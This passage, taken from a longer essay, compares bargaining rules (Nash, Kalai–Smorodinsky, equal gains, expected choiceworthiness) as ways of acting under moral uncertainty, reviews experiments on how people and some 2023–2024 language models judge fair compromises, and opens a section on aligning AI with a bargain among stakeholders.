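| Shares of the money, then trade | 19% chance of X, 81% chance of Z | 0.64 and 0.44 | No change |

The rescaling moves expected choiceworthiness and equal gains in opposite directions. Expected choiceworthiness switches to Y, which now scores 40 against 0.6 for X. Equal gains leaves T2 with almost nothing, because a 2 per cent chance of Z is now enough to make T2's gain equal to T1's.

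The rules also differ in how they use credences. Equal gains and the unweighted Kalai–Smorodinsky rule ignore them, so they would select Z even if the donor were 99 per cent sure of T1. "My favourite theory" uses them only to find the most probable theory, so the option it selects can change when she splits T1 into two variants.

### The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule

Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule compares each party's gain with the most that party could have gained. Let m₁ and m₂ be the largest gains the two parties could get from any option that leaves nobody below the disagreement point. The rule selects the outermost feasible point where the gains g₁ and g₂ satisfy

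g₁/m₁ = g₂/m₂

On a graph, this rule selects the last feasible point on the straight line from the disagreement point to the point where both parties would get their best outcomes at once. Changing a party's unit of utility multiplies its gain and its largest possible gain by the same number, so the rule is scale invariant, like Nash's.

The case for preferring the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule to Nash's comes from two problems with the disagreement point at (0, 0). In the first, the frontier has corners at (0, 1), (0.75, 0.75) and (1, 0), and both rules select (0.75, 0.75). In the second, the parties discover another option at (1, 0.7), so the frontier runs straight from (0, 1) to (1, 0.7). For any utility above zero the first party might demand, the second can now have more than before. Yet Nash's rule selects (1, 0.7), where the product of the utilities is largest, and the second party drops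 from 0.75 to 0.7. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule selects about (0.77, 0.77), which gives both parties more than they had in the first problem.

Kalai and Smorodinsky turned this complaint into their monotonicity axiom. The axiom applies when the feasible set changes so that the first party's best possible gain stays the same, but the second party can get at least as much as before at every utility for the first. The second party must then not end up with less. Only Nash's rule satisfies all four of his axioms, and it violates monotonicity, so Kalai and Smorodinsky gave up independence of irrelevant alternatives.

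A defender of Nash's rule can point out that the new option raises the first party's utility by a third and lowers the second's by only 7 per cent. Insisting on the old 0.75 would treat the previous bargain as something the second party already owned. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule also fails to protect everyone when the options improve. Suppose two parties can each gain 4, and no option gives either of them more. Both rules select (4, 4). If the parties then discover an option worth 8 to the first and nothing to the second, Nash's rule still selects (4, 4), but the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule moves to about (5.33, 2.67), so the second party loses a third of its gain because of an option that neither rule selects.

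Whether that loss is fair depends on whether a missed opportunity gives a party a claim to compensation. The first party used to give up nothing by accepting (4, 4), and it now gives up half of what it could have had. Anyone who thinks this sacrifice deserves compensation has a reason to reject independence. The equal-gains rule avoids both problems, because adding options never lowers the largest gain that all parties can share, but it requires a common unit.

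For moral uncertainty, there are two further reasons to prefer Nash's rule. The first is that the Kalai–Smorodinsky formula can waste utility when there are more than two parties. Suppose project A is worth 1 on T1 and T3 but 0 on T2, and project B is worth 1 on T2 and T3 but 0 on T1. With equal weights, Nash's rule selects a fair coin toss between the projects, which gives T1 and T2 an expected utility of ½ each and T3 a utility of 1. Since the best outcome for every theory is worth 1, the Kalai–Smorodinsky formula would give T3 only ½ as well, although this helps neither of the others. The formula needs an additional step to recover the lost utility.

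The other reason is that including credences in the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule can make its result depend on how the theories are listed. A natural way to include them is to make each theory's fraction of its best gain proportional to the credence in it. The first donor would then get utilities of about 0.65 on T1 and 0.43 on T2. But if she lists T1 as two identical theories with credences of 0.3 each, the utilities change to 0.46 and 0.62. T1's utility falls because its fraction is now based on a credence of 0.3 instead of 0.6, while T2's credence is still 0.4. The weighted Nash rule gives the same result either way.

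### Expected choiceworthiness without a common unit

Expected choiceworthiness needs a common unit, but we can construct one by giving every theory the same spread of utilities, as in Jenny's case. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this a structural approach to intertheoretic comparisons, and they consider the version of expected choiceworthiness that uses it the serious rival to Nash's rule. In their published abstract, they drop the 2019 draft's tentative verdict against bargaining and say that both approaches do many of the things people hoped a parliament of theories would do.

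The donor's case shows how close the two results can be. Her utilities already run from 0 to 1 on both theories, so we can vary her credence in T1 and compare the results.

| Credence in T1 | Weighted Nash: utilities on T1 and T2 | Expected choiceworthiness: utilities on T1 and T2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.55 and 0.55 | 0.55 and 0.55 |
| 0.54 | 0.55 and 0.55 | 0.55 and 0.55 |
| 0.56 | 0.56 and 0.54 | 1 and 0 |
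| 0.60 | 0.60 and 0.49 | 1 and 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 and 0.12 | 1 and 0 |

Both rules choose Z for certain until her credence in T1 reaches 0.55. Above that, expected choiceworthiness switches entirely to X, while Nash's rule moves towards X gradually. Ordinary decisions under uncertainty also have thresholds, so a sudden switch after a slight change of mind isn't necessarily an overreaction. For example, someone who finds an umbrella slightly annoying to carry leaves it at home when rain is unlikely and takes it when rain is a little more likely.

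Defenders of expected choiceworthiness argue from this resemblance that if maximising expected utility is the right response to uncertainty about the facts, it is also the right response to uncertainty about morality. Harry Lloyd, in his paper for the Happier Lives Institute, replies that a gambler who makes thousands of independent bets can expect good and bad luck to average out, but a person who keeps acting on the same moral theory can't. If T1 is false today, it will also be false in every later decision of the same kind. This reply weakens one argument for expected utility, but other arguments don't depend on repetition, including the one from the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, on which Nash's own rule relies.

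Plant uses two choices to show that the resemblance fails. In the first, you can either save one life for certain or take a gamble with a one-in-a-million chance of saving a billion lives. In the second, you can either save one life for certain or convert someone to a religion that you think has a one-in-a-million chance of being true, and according to which a conversion is worth as much as saving a billion lives. Expected choiceworthiness treats the gamble and the conversion alike. Plant thinks only choosing the conversion is a mistake, because the billion lives certainly matter, whereas the conversion very probably achieves nothing. But many people would also hesitate to take the gamble, and the two choices give them no reason to treat the two kinds of uncertainty differently.

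The case for expected choiceworthiness is strongest when two theories seem to share a real unit. William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord describe two versions of utilitarianism that agree about human welfare, but only one counts animals. It seems obvious to them that saving a human life is worth the same on both versions. If so, a decision affecting a billion animals has far higher stakes on the version that counts them, and a rule that gives both versions the same range discards this difference.

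Lloyd denies that the comparison is obvious. The version that counts animals sometimes recommends harming a human to help animals, so one could just as well say that it gives people less weight. He also argues that some theories clearly have no common unit. Total utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the sum of happiness, and average utilitarianism ranks them by happiness per person. Suppose a policy would increase the population from 6 billion to 24 billion but halve average happiness. If one unit of total happiness counts for as much as one unit of average happiness, the stakes are 12 billion times higher on the total view than on the average view.

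We could divide the total view's figures by 12 billion to make the stakes equal. But if another policy would add 1 billion people to the original 6 billion and lower average happiness by 0.1 per cent, the stakes would then be about 83 times higher on the total view. Lloyd concludes that no exchange rate is plausible in every case. This conclusion is less damaging than he suggests, because two theories with a common unit can still disagree about which decisions matter most. His example does show that the right rate would be hard to identify, since nothing in either theory determines which policy should have equal stakes.

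### Giving each theory its own resources

Plant, Lloyd, and Kaczmarek et al. start by dividing the agent's resources among the theories in proportion to her credences. Their proposals differ in how much they specify after that.

Plant relies on ordinary intuitions about bargaining instead of a formula. If the theories agree on how to spend the money, the sub-agents spend it together. If each cares only about its own cause, they spend their shares separately. If their projects would cancel out, they look for something that both value. When the agent can't divide the choice, as with a single meal, Plant considers letting the theory with more credence overpower the other, which would turn his view into "my favourite theory". He expects this to be rare, because the weaker sub-agent could later refuse to cooperate when the stronger one needs its help.

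Lloyd replaces these intuitions with an economic model. Each theory's representative can spend or sell its share of the agent's money and working time, and can sign contracts. The agent should do whatever the representatives' actions add up to. For example, if one theory calls for climate research and another for donations to global health, the second theory's representative might sell some of its share of the agent's working hours to the first theory's representative and donate the money. The agent would then spend more of her career on climate research and give more of her income to health.

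Kaczmarek and colleagues keep the division into shares but use Nash's unweighted rule to settle any trade. Their disagreement point is what would happen if each representative spent its share separately. The difference from the weighted Nash rule is clear if Jane's credences are instead 0.9 in total utilitarianism and 0.1 in anti-natalism. The utilities are still 10 for a theory's favourite, −10 for the other theory's favourite and 3 for malaria nets.

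| Rule | Fertility treatment | Contraception | Nets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide in proportion to credence, no trade | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Expected choiceworthiness, figures as a common unit | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Shares of the money, then trade | 78% | 0% | 22% |
| Weighted Nash, worst results as disagreement point | 71% | 0% | 29% |

Without a trade, Jane's spending on contraception would cancel out a ninth of her spending on fertility treatment. Utilitarianism's representative won't agree to give everything to nets, because that is worth only 3 on that theory, while dividing the money is worth 8. But both theories gain if some of the fertility money goes to nets in exchange for ending the spending on contraception. Under the weighted Nash rule, utilitarianism ends up with exactly 8, so anti-natalism gets all the benefit of avoiding the waste. If each theory owns a share of the money, the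 two divide that benefit.

Ownership also changes how a theory's attitude to risk affects the result. Lloyd imagines a donor with a credence of 0.6 in a theory that favours global health and 0.4 in one that favours future generations. On the health theory, utility is the square root of health's share of the money. On the other theory, utility is proportional to future generations' share. With a random dictator as the disagreement point, the weighted Nash rule gives health only about 50 per cent. The health theory has a weak position in the bargain because it treats 36 per cent of the money for certain as being as good as a 60 per cent chance of all of it. If the disagreement point is each theory's worst result, health gets even less, about 43 per cent.

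If each theory owns its share, the donor gives 60 per cent to health and 40 per cent to future generations, since there is no gamble to avoid and no trade that would benefit both. Lloyd sees no reason why a theory's caution about gambles should reduce its budget. His objection is convincing if the square root represents only an attitude to risk. If it means that extra money for health does less and less good, there is some reason to send more elsewhere.

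Kaczmarek and colleagues also get an answer for George, who is choosing between his dream car and saving a child's life. Commonsense morality is indifferent between the two, which made the Nash product zero whatever he did. If he has 10 per cent credence in Singer's demanding view, its representative donates a tenth of his savings, and commonsense morality's representative can spend the rest on the car or donate that too. They therefore think George may give either a tenth or everything. Expected choiceworthiness would require him to give everything, since donating is better on one theory and no worse on the other. Strong Pareto optimality rules out giving only a tenth for the same reason, and Kaczmarek and colleagues include it among Nash's axioms, so letting George keep nine tenths of his savings means accepting an outcome that one of those axioms forbids.

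Lloyd departs further from Nash by choosing a rule for trades, Position Maximin, that works without utilities. This allows theories to take part even if they only rank options or treat risk in unusual ways. We first list the outcomes that are on the Pareto frontier and no worse than the disagreement point for anyone. An outcome's score for a party is the fraction of the listed outcomes that the party considers no better than it. The rule selects the outcome whose lowest score is highest. For example, if one party ranks three outcomes X, Z, Y from best to worst and the other ranks them Y, Z, X, the compromise Z scores 2/3 for both, while X and Y each score 1/3 for one party, so the rule selects Z.

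The drawback is that the scores depend on how finely we list the outcomes. Suppose we add two slight variations on Y, which the first party likes a little less than Y and the second a little more. With five outcomes on the list, Z scores 4/5 for the first party but only 2/5 for the second, and Y scores 3/5 for both, so the rule switches to Y. Nash's rule would still select Z if Z is nearly as good as each party's favourite, while Y and its variations are nearly worthless to the first party. Lloyd avoids some of this problem by measuring divisible resources on standard scales, such as hours or dollars. He presents Position Maximin only as one promising option.

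Lloyd's theory also revises old bargains when the agent learns something new. In one of his examples, there is a 20 per cent chance that more money will arrive next year, and according to T1, one use of that money would be a disaster. T1's representative gives up its whole share this year in exchange for control of about half of T2's share next year if the money comes. If it does come, Lloyd would have the agent work out what the two representatives would have agreed to had they known this all along, so that she isn't bound by outdated evidence. T1's representative then controls only about a tenth of T2's share. But the original deal was a form of insurance for T1, and it is worth much less if the payout shrinks whenever the money arrives.

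### The Moral Parliament Tool

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, built the Moral Parliament Tool, a program that runs the same moral views through several of these rules. Users give seats to worldviews according to how much credence they give each one. Each worldview specifies, among other things, which creatures matter, how much future people count and how much risk is acceptable. The program uses these specifications to score 19 hypothetical charitable projects.

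In one test, Rethink Priorities based the seats on a 2019 survey of effective altruists, people who try to find the most effective ways of doing good. The delegates, two thirds of whom were utilitarians of various kinds, allocated money among nine projects: three in global health and development, three in animal welfare and three aimed at preventing global catastrophes.

| Rule | Where the money went |
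|---|---|
| My favourite theory | Preventing global catastrophes |
| Expected choiceworthiness | Shrimp welfare and AI |
| Ranked-choice voting | Shrimp welfare |
| Approval voting | Several projects in different areas |
| Marketplace and Nash | The widest spread of projects |

The marketplace and Nash results were very similar, but this isn't independent evidence that the two rules agree. Rethink Priorities' *Metanormative Methods* explains that the tool's version of Nash's rule starts from the marketplace result, in which each worldview spends its own share, and departs from it only if a change would benefit every party. Such changes are rare in the tool. Two worldviews with different favourites can compromise on a shared second choice if it is more than half as good as each favourite. The first donor's project Z just meets this condition, with a utility of 0.55. With more worldviews, a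 compromise is harder to arrange because it has to benefit all of them.

The tool also leaves out deals that depend on future events, which Rethink Priorities thinks might be among the most common in a real moral bargain. A full version of Nash's rule could therefore differ more from the marketplace. The starting position would also change if the disagreement point were each worldview's worst result instead of its share of the budget.

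The wide spread may also come from the tool's default assumption that extra money for a project does less and less good, which gives even a single worldview a reason to fund several projects. Rethink Priorities report that the general pattern remains when they remove this assumption. Without diminishing returns, maximizing expected choiceworthiness gives no reason to diversify, but the marketplace and Nash rules still divide the budget because each worldview controls part of it.

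Rethink Priorities also tested how the results change when one project's expected effects are larger. The Cassandra Fund, a hypothetical project to raise awareness of threats to human survival, did poorly under expected choiceworthiness, Nash's rule and approval voting. When its expected effects were made ten times larger, the first two rules favoured it, but approval voting still didn't. This is consistent with the scale invariance of Nash's rule. Multiplying all of a worldview's utilities by ten changes only their unit, whereas multiplying one project's effects improves that project relative to its competitors.

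Nash's rule doesn't need intertheoretic comparisons, because it is scale invariant. A footnote in *Metanormative Methods* mistakenly suggests that it does need them because it multiplies the worldviews' gains together.

Approval voting requires somebody to set a threshold. By default, the tool's delegates approve any allocation that gives them at least 80 per cent of their best possible utility. If the first donor could fund only one project, delegates for T1 would approve X, delegates for T2 would approve Y, and X would win with 60 per cent of the votes. With a threshold of 50 per cent, all the delegates would approve Z. The voting rule needs no common unit of utility, but its result depends on the threshold much as the result of Nash's rule depends on the disagreement point.

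### Disagreement about the rule itself

A person who is unsure which moral theory is true may also be unsure which of these rules to use. She could divide her credence among the rules and treat them as parties to a second bargain. But she would need a rule for that bargain, and she might be unsure which one to use. Plant says he isn't certain that internal bargaining helps with this regress. Lloyd argues that someone who rejects the analogy between moral and factual uncertainty can be certain of a single rule for moral uncertainty, which would stop the regress. His argument shows that such certainty is consistent, but it doesn't show that anyone has good grounds for it.

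The choice of rule matters only when the rules select different options. If the first donor had equal credence in T1 and T2, expected choiceworthiness on her original figures, equal gains, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule and Nash's rule would all select Z.

When people disagree about which rule to use, they may fail to reach any agreement. Stastny, Riché and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, consider two companies that separately train AI systems to negotiate for them. They use a version of a well-known game in which two players want to attend the same concert, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. Neither gains anything if they go to different concerts. The payoffs might be as follows.

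| Outcome | First player | Second player | Sum | Smallest | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bach | 4 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Stravinsky | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Fair coin toss between them | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

Maximising the sum selects Bach, maximising the smallest payoff selects Stravinsky, and Nash's rule selects the coin toss. If one company trained its system to maximise the sum and another trained its system to maximise the smallest payoff, the two systems would go to different concerts and get nothing, even if both companies were acting in good faith.

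Stastny and colleagues propose training systems that can act on more than one standard of fairness, so that they can look for one both sides accept. In their experiments, this substantially increased cooperation. This approach can't remove the problem entirely, because a system that accepts a wide range of standards gives the other side a reason to insist on its favourite. A system that accepts fewer is harder to exploit but more likely to fail to reach a deal.

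Game theorists have also proposed safe Pareto improvements, which aim to make everyone better off without requiring them to agree on which rule is fair. The parties change the consequences of what their representatives do so that nobody can end up worse off than under the original arrangement. In the concert game, they might agree in advance that if the negotiation fails and their representatives choose different concerts, the parties will get 1 and 0.5 instead of nothing.

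However, a better fallback can make failure more likely, because each system has less to lose by insisting on its own concert. If the systems then failed to agree where they would otherwise have agreed on Stravinsky, the players would get 1 and 0.5 instead of 2 each. The improvement is safe only if the systems negotiate exactly as they would if failure were still worth nothing.

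## How people divide gains and judge compromises in experiments

So far the case for each rule has rested on its axioms and on a few philosophers' and economists' judgments about invented examples. Experiments add evidence from more people. In some, two strangers bargain for their own money, while in others, people with nothing at stake choose the best compromise between other people. Nash's rule predicts the bargains poorly when the bargainers can compare their earnings, but it matches most people's choices in the main study of compromise.

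### Dividing dollars and poker chips

In *Two-person bargaining*, Nydegger and Owen (1974) tested Nash's axioms on 30 pairs of male students who sat face to face. Ten pairs divided a dollar. Another ten did the same, but player I could have at most 60 cents. The last ten divided 60 poker chips, each worth 2 cents to player I and 1 cent to player II. Pairs that failed to agree got none of the money.

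| Problem | Nash's prediction (cents to I and II) | Kalai–Smorodinsky prediction | What all ten pairs did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide a dollar | 50 and 50 | 50 and 50 | 50 and 50 |
| Player I can have at most 60 cents | 50 and 50 | 37.5 and 62.5 | 50 and 50 |
| Divide 60 chips | 60 and 30 | 60 and 30 | 40 and 40 |

Nydegger and Owen concluded that Pareto optimality, symmetry and independence of irrelevant alternatives held but scale invariance failed. Under scale invariance, doubling the value of player I's chips should not have changed how the pairs divided them, but player I ended up with 20 chips and player II with 40.

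The support for independence is weaker than it looks, because splitting the money equally explains all 30 agreements, and people who split equally will ignore a cap of 60 cents. The second problem counts against the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule but gives no reason to prefer Nash's rule to equal gains.

The experiment also treated money as utility. Roth and Malouf (1979), in *Game-theoretic models and the role of information in bargaining*, avoided this by having pairs divide lottery tickets. As Roth and Malouf (1982) explain in *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining*, a player with 40 per cent of the tickets had a 40 per cent chance of winning a personal prize and otherwise got nothing. If the prize has utility 1 and getting nothing has utility 0, a player's share of the tickets is a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, whatever the player's attitude to risk.

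The players bargained anonymously through computer terminals. In 11 pairs each player knew both prizes, and in 8 pairs each knew only their own. Nash's rule predicts an equal division of the tickets in every game, because changing a prize only changes the unit of utility. The table shows player 1's average lead over player 2, in percentage points.

| Prizes for players 1 and 2 | Lead that equalises expected money | Average lead, both prizes known | Average lead, only own prize known |
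|---|---|---|---|
| $1 and $1 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| $1 and $1, player 2 limited to 60% of tickets | 0 | 1.9 | −1.3 |
| $1.25 and $3.75 | 50 | 34.6 | −2.5 |
| $1.25 and $3.75, player 2 limited to 60% of tickets | 50 | 21.6 | 2.5 |

Players who didn't know each other's prizes divided the lottery tickets almost equally. When they knew both prizes, the player with the smaller prize got more tickets, though usually not enough to equalise expected winnings. Classical game theory doesn't account for this effect because, as Roth and Murnighan (1982) point out in *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, it assumes that the formal description of a game contains everything relevant to playing it rationally.

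The results for players who knew only their own prize seem to favour Nash's rule, but they also fit a simpler habit of splitting equally whatever both players can see. Roth and Malouf's 1982 experiment separated these explanations by using chips that the players couldn't exchange one for one. In one game, player 1 could have up to 150 chips, but each chip for player 2 reduced that maximum by two. Nash's rule would give player 1 an average of 75 chips and player 2 an average of 37.5, a lead of 37.5. Among pairs who knew only the value of their own chips, player 1's average lead in games of this type was between 2 and 7. Most of these pairs took 50 chips each, so scale invariance failed here too.

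When player 2's chips were worth three times as much as player 1's and both players knew it, most agreements lay between equal chips and equal money. The results again supported independence, since capping player 2's chips had no significant effect. They also supported efficiency, since players agreed in 177 of 184 games and 164 of those agreements were Pareto optimal.

Most pairs didn't insist on equality when it would only have wasted gains. In a related game, player 1 could have up to a 60 per cent chance of winning the larger of two prizes and player 2 up to a 30 per cent chance, and both could reach their maximum at once. Of 19 pairs, 17 chose 60 and 30, and only one chose 30 each. In another game, the two chances could total at most 90 per cent, and player 2's chance could be at most 40 per cent. Ten of 19 pairs agreed on 50 and 40, which is the division Nash's rule selects. The Kalai–Smorodinsky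 rule selects about 62 and 28.

A defender of Nash's rule can say that these experiments measured the wrong utilities. If players care about fairness as well as their own winnings, an equal division of money may be worth more to them than their share of the tickets indicates. The experiments are therefore evidence against scale invariance only if we assume that players care solely about their own rewards. But this defence makes the rule hard to use, because we would have to measure each party's concern for fairness before we could use the rule to find a fair division.

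### Chicken farms in Paris and Tokyo

A much larger test confirmed most of these results. For *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining*, Navarro and Veszteg (2020) recruited 102 people in Paris and 108 in Tokyo. In each round, two strangers had five minutes to divide 150 virtual hens, and could chat and make any offers they liked. The hens laid eggs that the players sold for real money. The 12 versions of the problem differed in how many eggs each player's hens laid, how many hens each player kept without a deal, and whether a heavy tax applied above a certain income.

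Pairs reached agreement 86 per cent of the time, and about 99 per cent of the agreements used all the hens. In the one fully symmetric version, 94 of 105 pairs divided the hens equally. Navarro and Veszteg found support for independence, since taxing incomes above the level players would have agreed to without the tax didn't affect the agreements. They also found support for monotonicity, the axiom Kalai and Smorodinsky used instead of independence, but scale invariance failed in both cities.

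A more surprising failure involved the disagreement point. In one version, player A's hens laid two eggs each and player B's laid one each. If they made no deal, A would keep 90 hens and B would keep 30. Several rules would divide the hens as follows.

| Rule | Hens for A and B | Earnings for A and B |
|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 90 and 30 | 180 and 30 |
| Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky | 105 and 45 | 210 and 45 |
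| Equal gains | 100 and 50 | 200 and 50 |
| Deal-me-out | 90 and 60 | 180 and 60 |
| Equal earnings | 50 and 100 | 100 and 100 |

Just over half of the agreements in this version left A with less than the 180 A could have had by refusing every offer. Under bargaining theory, a rational player would never accept such an agreement. But players rarely agreed to equal earnings in versions where this would have cost one of them 62 per cent or more of their disagreement payoff.

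Roles changed at random between rounds, so a player who gave up money as A might later be B and benefit from the same custom. This could explain some of the generosity, but the players met a new anonymous partner each time and couldn't count on being repaid.

Across all 12 versions, equal earnings was the most common agreement. The "deal-me-out" rule's predictions came closest on average. This rule divides earnings equally unless that would leave one player worse off than with no deal, in which case that player gets exactly the disagreement payoff and the other gets the rest. Binmore's model treats a worker's outside job in much the same way. Nash's rule and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule predicted poorly.

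Fairness also helps explain why some talks failed. In 64 per cent of the pairs that didn't agree, the player with the weaker fallback refused to earn less than the partner, even when the partner's first offer was better than no deal. Navarro and Veszteg suggest that these players were willing to give up earnings to show that they had a veto.

### Choosing a compromise between other people

Someone who accepts an equal split may want to be fair, or may just want to finish the negotiation. Moore and colleagues removed the bargaining by asking people to advise a local health department on which of three proposals was "the best compromise". Each proposal would benefit three groups of the same size by different amounts. Depending on the case, the benefit was fewer days' wait for an appointment, fewer minutes' travel, more years of life or a lower cost per visit. In this example, the benefits are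 dollars off the average cost of a visit.

| Proposal | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 51 | 1 | 1 | 53 | 51 |
| Two | 1 | 101 | 101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Three | 51 | 51 | 51 | 153 | 132,651 |

Proposal two has the highest sum of benefits, but proposal three has the highest Nash product. Moore and colleagues found only 162 such conflicts among the 19,657 possible cases in which every benefit is 1, 51 or 101. They used 18 of the conflicts, along with some cases in which the two rules agree.

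Some participants saw only the numbers. Others also saw a bar chart showing the sum as an area, a three-dimensional chart showing the product as a volume, or both. Each of these four conditions had 102 participants, who each judged four cases.

| Charts shown | Chose the product's favourite when the rules disagreed | Chose the sum's favourite when the rules disagreed | Chose the shared favourite when the rules agreed |
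|---|---|---|---|
| None | 116 of 216 (54%) | 37 of 216 (17%) | 56 of 132 (42%) |
| Area | 165 of 216 (76%) | 26 of 216 (12%) | 97 of 132 (73%) |
| Volume | 145 of 216 (67%) | 38 of 216 (18%) | 85 of 132 (64%) |
| Both | 158 of 216 (73%) | 24 of 216 (11%) | 100 of 132 (76%) |

Random guessing would give about 33 per cent in each column. The product led by a wide margin in all four conditions. Its share was largest with the area chart, even though that chart should have favoured the sum if it favoured either one. Participants showed the same trend in a second set of cases, where the benefits were random numbers from 1 to 101.

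Moore and colleagues know of only one earlier study of this comparison, *Focal points and bargaining* (1993), in which Binmore and others conditioned players to use one of four bargaining solutions and then tested whether they kept using it. Moore and colleagues report that players were harder to condition to use the solution that maximises the sum of payoffs.

### What the cases can and can't separate

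When groups are equal and every benefit is 1, 51 or 101, the sum and the product can have different clear winners only if one proposal gives every group 51 and another gives two groups 101 and the third group 1. The main result therefore concerns a single trade-off, despite the number of cases in the main set. Most people would give up about a quarter of the total benefit to avoid leaving one group with almost nothing, but many rules besides Nash's lead to the same choice.

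With these three benefit levels, the product ranks all possible proposals in exactly the same order as maximin with ties broken by comparing the next worst-off groups. Moore and colleagues report a strong preference for the product over maximin, but only the random benefits could produce cases in which maximin clearly favours a different proposal. They also cite other evidence that people don't care only about the worst-off, from studies by Justin Bruner and by Norman Frohlich and colleagues in which participants preferred the largest total to maximin.

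A sum with a penalty for inequality is harder to rule out. Moore and colleagues tested a rule that maximises

(1 − α) × total benefit − α × average gap between groups

where α runs from 0, for no concern about inequality, to 1, for no concern about anything else. This differs from the family of rules that includes Nash's, because it subtracts inequality directly. Participants preferred the product's choice at every α where the two rules disagreed. But at 0.2 and 0.3 the rules never disagreed in the cases used for this test, and at 0.4 they disagreed in only 24 of 336 answers. A sum with a moderate penalty explains the main results about as well as the product does.

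The study doesn't test scale invariance either. Within each case, every group's benefit was in the same unit, so participants could compare the groups directly. When bargainers can make such comparisons, they depart from Nash's rule if a change of scale means that equal tickets no longer give equal money. Choosing the option with the highest Nash product when the units match isn't evidence that people would ignore a difference in units.

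Moore and colleagues also left the disagreement point implicit. They multiplied the benefits as given, which sets the disagreement point at zero, although a footnote describes it as one. This makes no difference for the proposals in the example, since measuring gains from one gives proposal three a product of 125,000 and proposal two a product of zero. Zero is a natural choice because the benefits are improvements on the present, but the researchers did not tell participants what would happen if the groups failed to agree.

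The participants were US adults on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They had to pass a 13-question test of chart reading, which only 646 of 3,239 people did. Those who passed were more likely to understand the cases but less typical of the public. The survey took about six minutes on average, and payment did not depend on the answers. Herreiner and Puppe (2007) note that critics often fault fairness questionnaires for giving people too little incentive. Paying for particular answers would defeat the survey's purpose, but a flat payment gives people little reason to think hard.

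Moore and colleagues applied both rules to three existing collections of moral judgements to see how often the rules disagreed. In the Moral Machine data, on whom a self-driving car should save, they disagreed in 89 of 12,600 comparisons, or 0.7 per cent. In NLPositionality, which records how different demographic groups rate everyday behaviour, they disagreed in 3 of 291, or 1 per cent. For Value Kaleidoscope, a collection of values that a language model judged relevant to moral dilemmas, Moore and colleagues report a rate of 15 per cent, but their counts, 1,521 of 98,694, give about 1.5 per cent. When benefits were drawn at random, the rate was 17 per cent. Moore and colleagues call these figures ballparks because they depend heavily on how one turns the data into utilities.

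### The same questions put to language models

Moore and colleagues also gave the cases to several language models from 2023 and early 2024, with written calculations in place of the charts. When the rules disagreed and the prompt included no calculations, OpenAI's GPT-4 chose the option with the largest product in 63 of 72 answers, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus did so in 67 of 72. Neither ever chose the option with the largest sum. GPT-3.5 was less consistent, choosing the option with the largest product 53 times, and the older davinci-002 performed at chance.

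The models chose the proposal with the largest product more often than people did when the two rules disagreed, but they did much worse when the rules agreed. Without calculations, GPT-4 chose the shared favourite in only 16 of 40 answers and Claude 3 Opus in 18 of 40, not significantly better than guessing. A model that was maximising the product would have chosen correctly in both types of case. GPT-4 could usually identify the largest product when asked for it directly, so poor arithmetic doesn't explain the difference. It may have favoured proposals that looked even, such as 51 for everyone. People who saw no charts showed a milder version of the same pattern, with 54 per cent choosing the largest product when the rules disagreed and 42 per cent when they agreed. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the results are evidence only about early systems.

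### What popular agreement can show

The bargaining experiments are direct evidence against Nash's rule as a prediction of how people negotiate, but they bear less directly on it as a standard of fairness. Nydegger and Owen accepted that irrational behaviour in a laboratory doesn't undermine the logic of an axiom.

*On Dividing Justly* (Yaari and Bar-Hillel, 1984) defends using people's judgements as evidence. It describes a cycle in which we propose axioms, work out which rule satisfies them, compare the rule's results with observed moral judgements, and revise the axioms if the conflict is too great. John Rawls called the end of this process reflective equilibrium. Only considered judgements by disinterested people count, and at some point we may keep the theory and reject a judgement that conflicts with it.

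By that standard, neither type of experiment provides ideal evidence. Bargainers have a stake in the outcome, although this makes it more informative when a player in the stronger position accepts less than the disagreement payoff. Moore and colleagues' participants had no stake, but they answered quickly. They also answered a question about compromise, and a utilitarian could agree that proposal three is the best compromise while still thinking the health department should choose proposal two because it does the most good.

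Agreement with a rule's verdict is also weaker evidence than agreement with its reasons. Yaari and Bar-Hillel list differences in needs, tastes and beliefs among the possible reasons for dividing goods unequally. Suppose 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados are to be divided between Jones and Smith. Jones gets 2 units of benefit from each grapefruit and none from avocados, while Smith gets 1 unit from each grapefruit and each avocado.

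| Rule | Jones gets | Smith gets |
|---|---|---|
| Nash, nothing without agreement | 12 grapefruit | 12 avocados |
| Nash, equal split without agreement | 9 grapefruit | 3 grapefruit and 12 avocados |
| Equal benefit | 8 grapefruit | 4 grapefruit and 12 avocados |

If the units measure vitamins that both men need to stay healthy, the case for equal benefit is strong. If they measure enjoyment, it is less clear that Smith deserves extra grapefruit because he enjoys each one less. Nash's rule gives the same answer in both cases, since it uses only the utilities and the disagreement point. Someone who thinks it matters whether the units measure vitamins or enjoyment will sometimes disagree with the rule, whatever disagreement point we choose.

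Conclusions about moral uncertainty are even harder to draw, because none of these experiments had moral theories as parties. People may choose 51 for every group because giving one group almost nothing would be unfair to it, but a moral theory can't be treated unfairly. Moore and colleagues suggest applying their methods to conflicts within one person, such as wanting a burger but worrying about animal welfare. Such a study could test whether people still prefer compromise when no one would be treated unfairly without it.

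## The case for aligning AI with a bargain among stakeholders

The people an AI system affects rarely share the same values. A system that advises judges on sentencing, for example, can't satisfy both citizens who think punishment should fit the crime and those who think it should only prevent reoffending. Somebody has to choose an alignment target, meaning the values, instructions or agreement that should guide the system.

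Developers who align AI with a bargain among stakeholders look for terms that people with different moral views could accept, whoever is right. They could instead build in the moral theory they believe, or treat the distribution of opinions as evidence about which theory is true.

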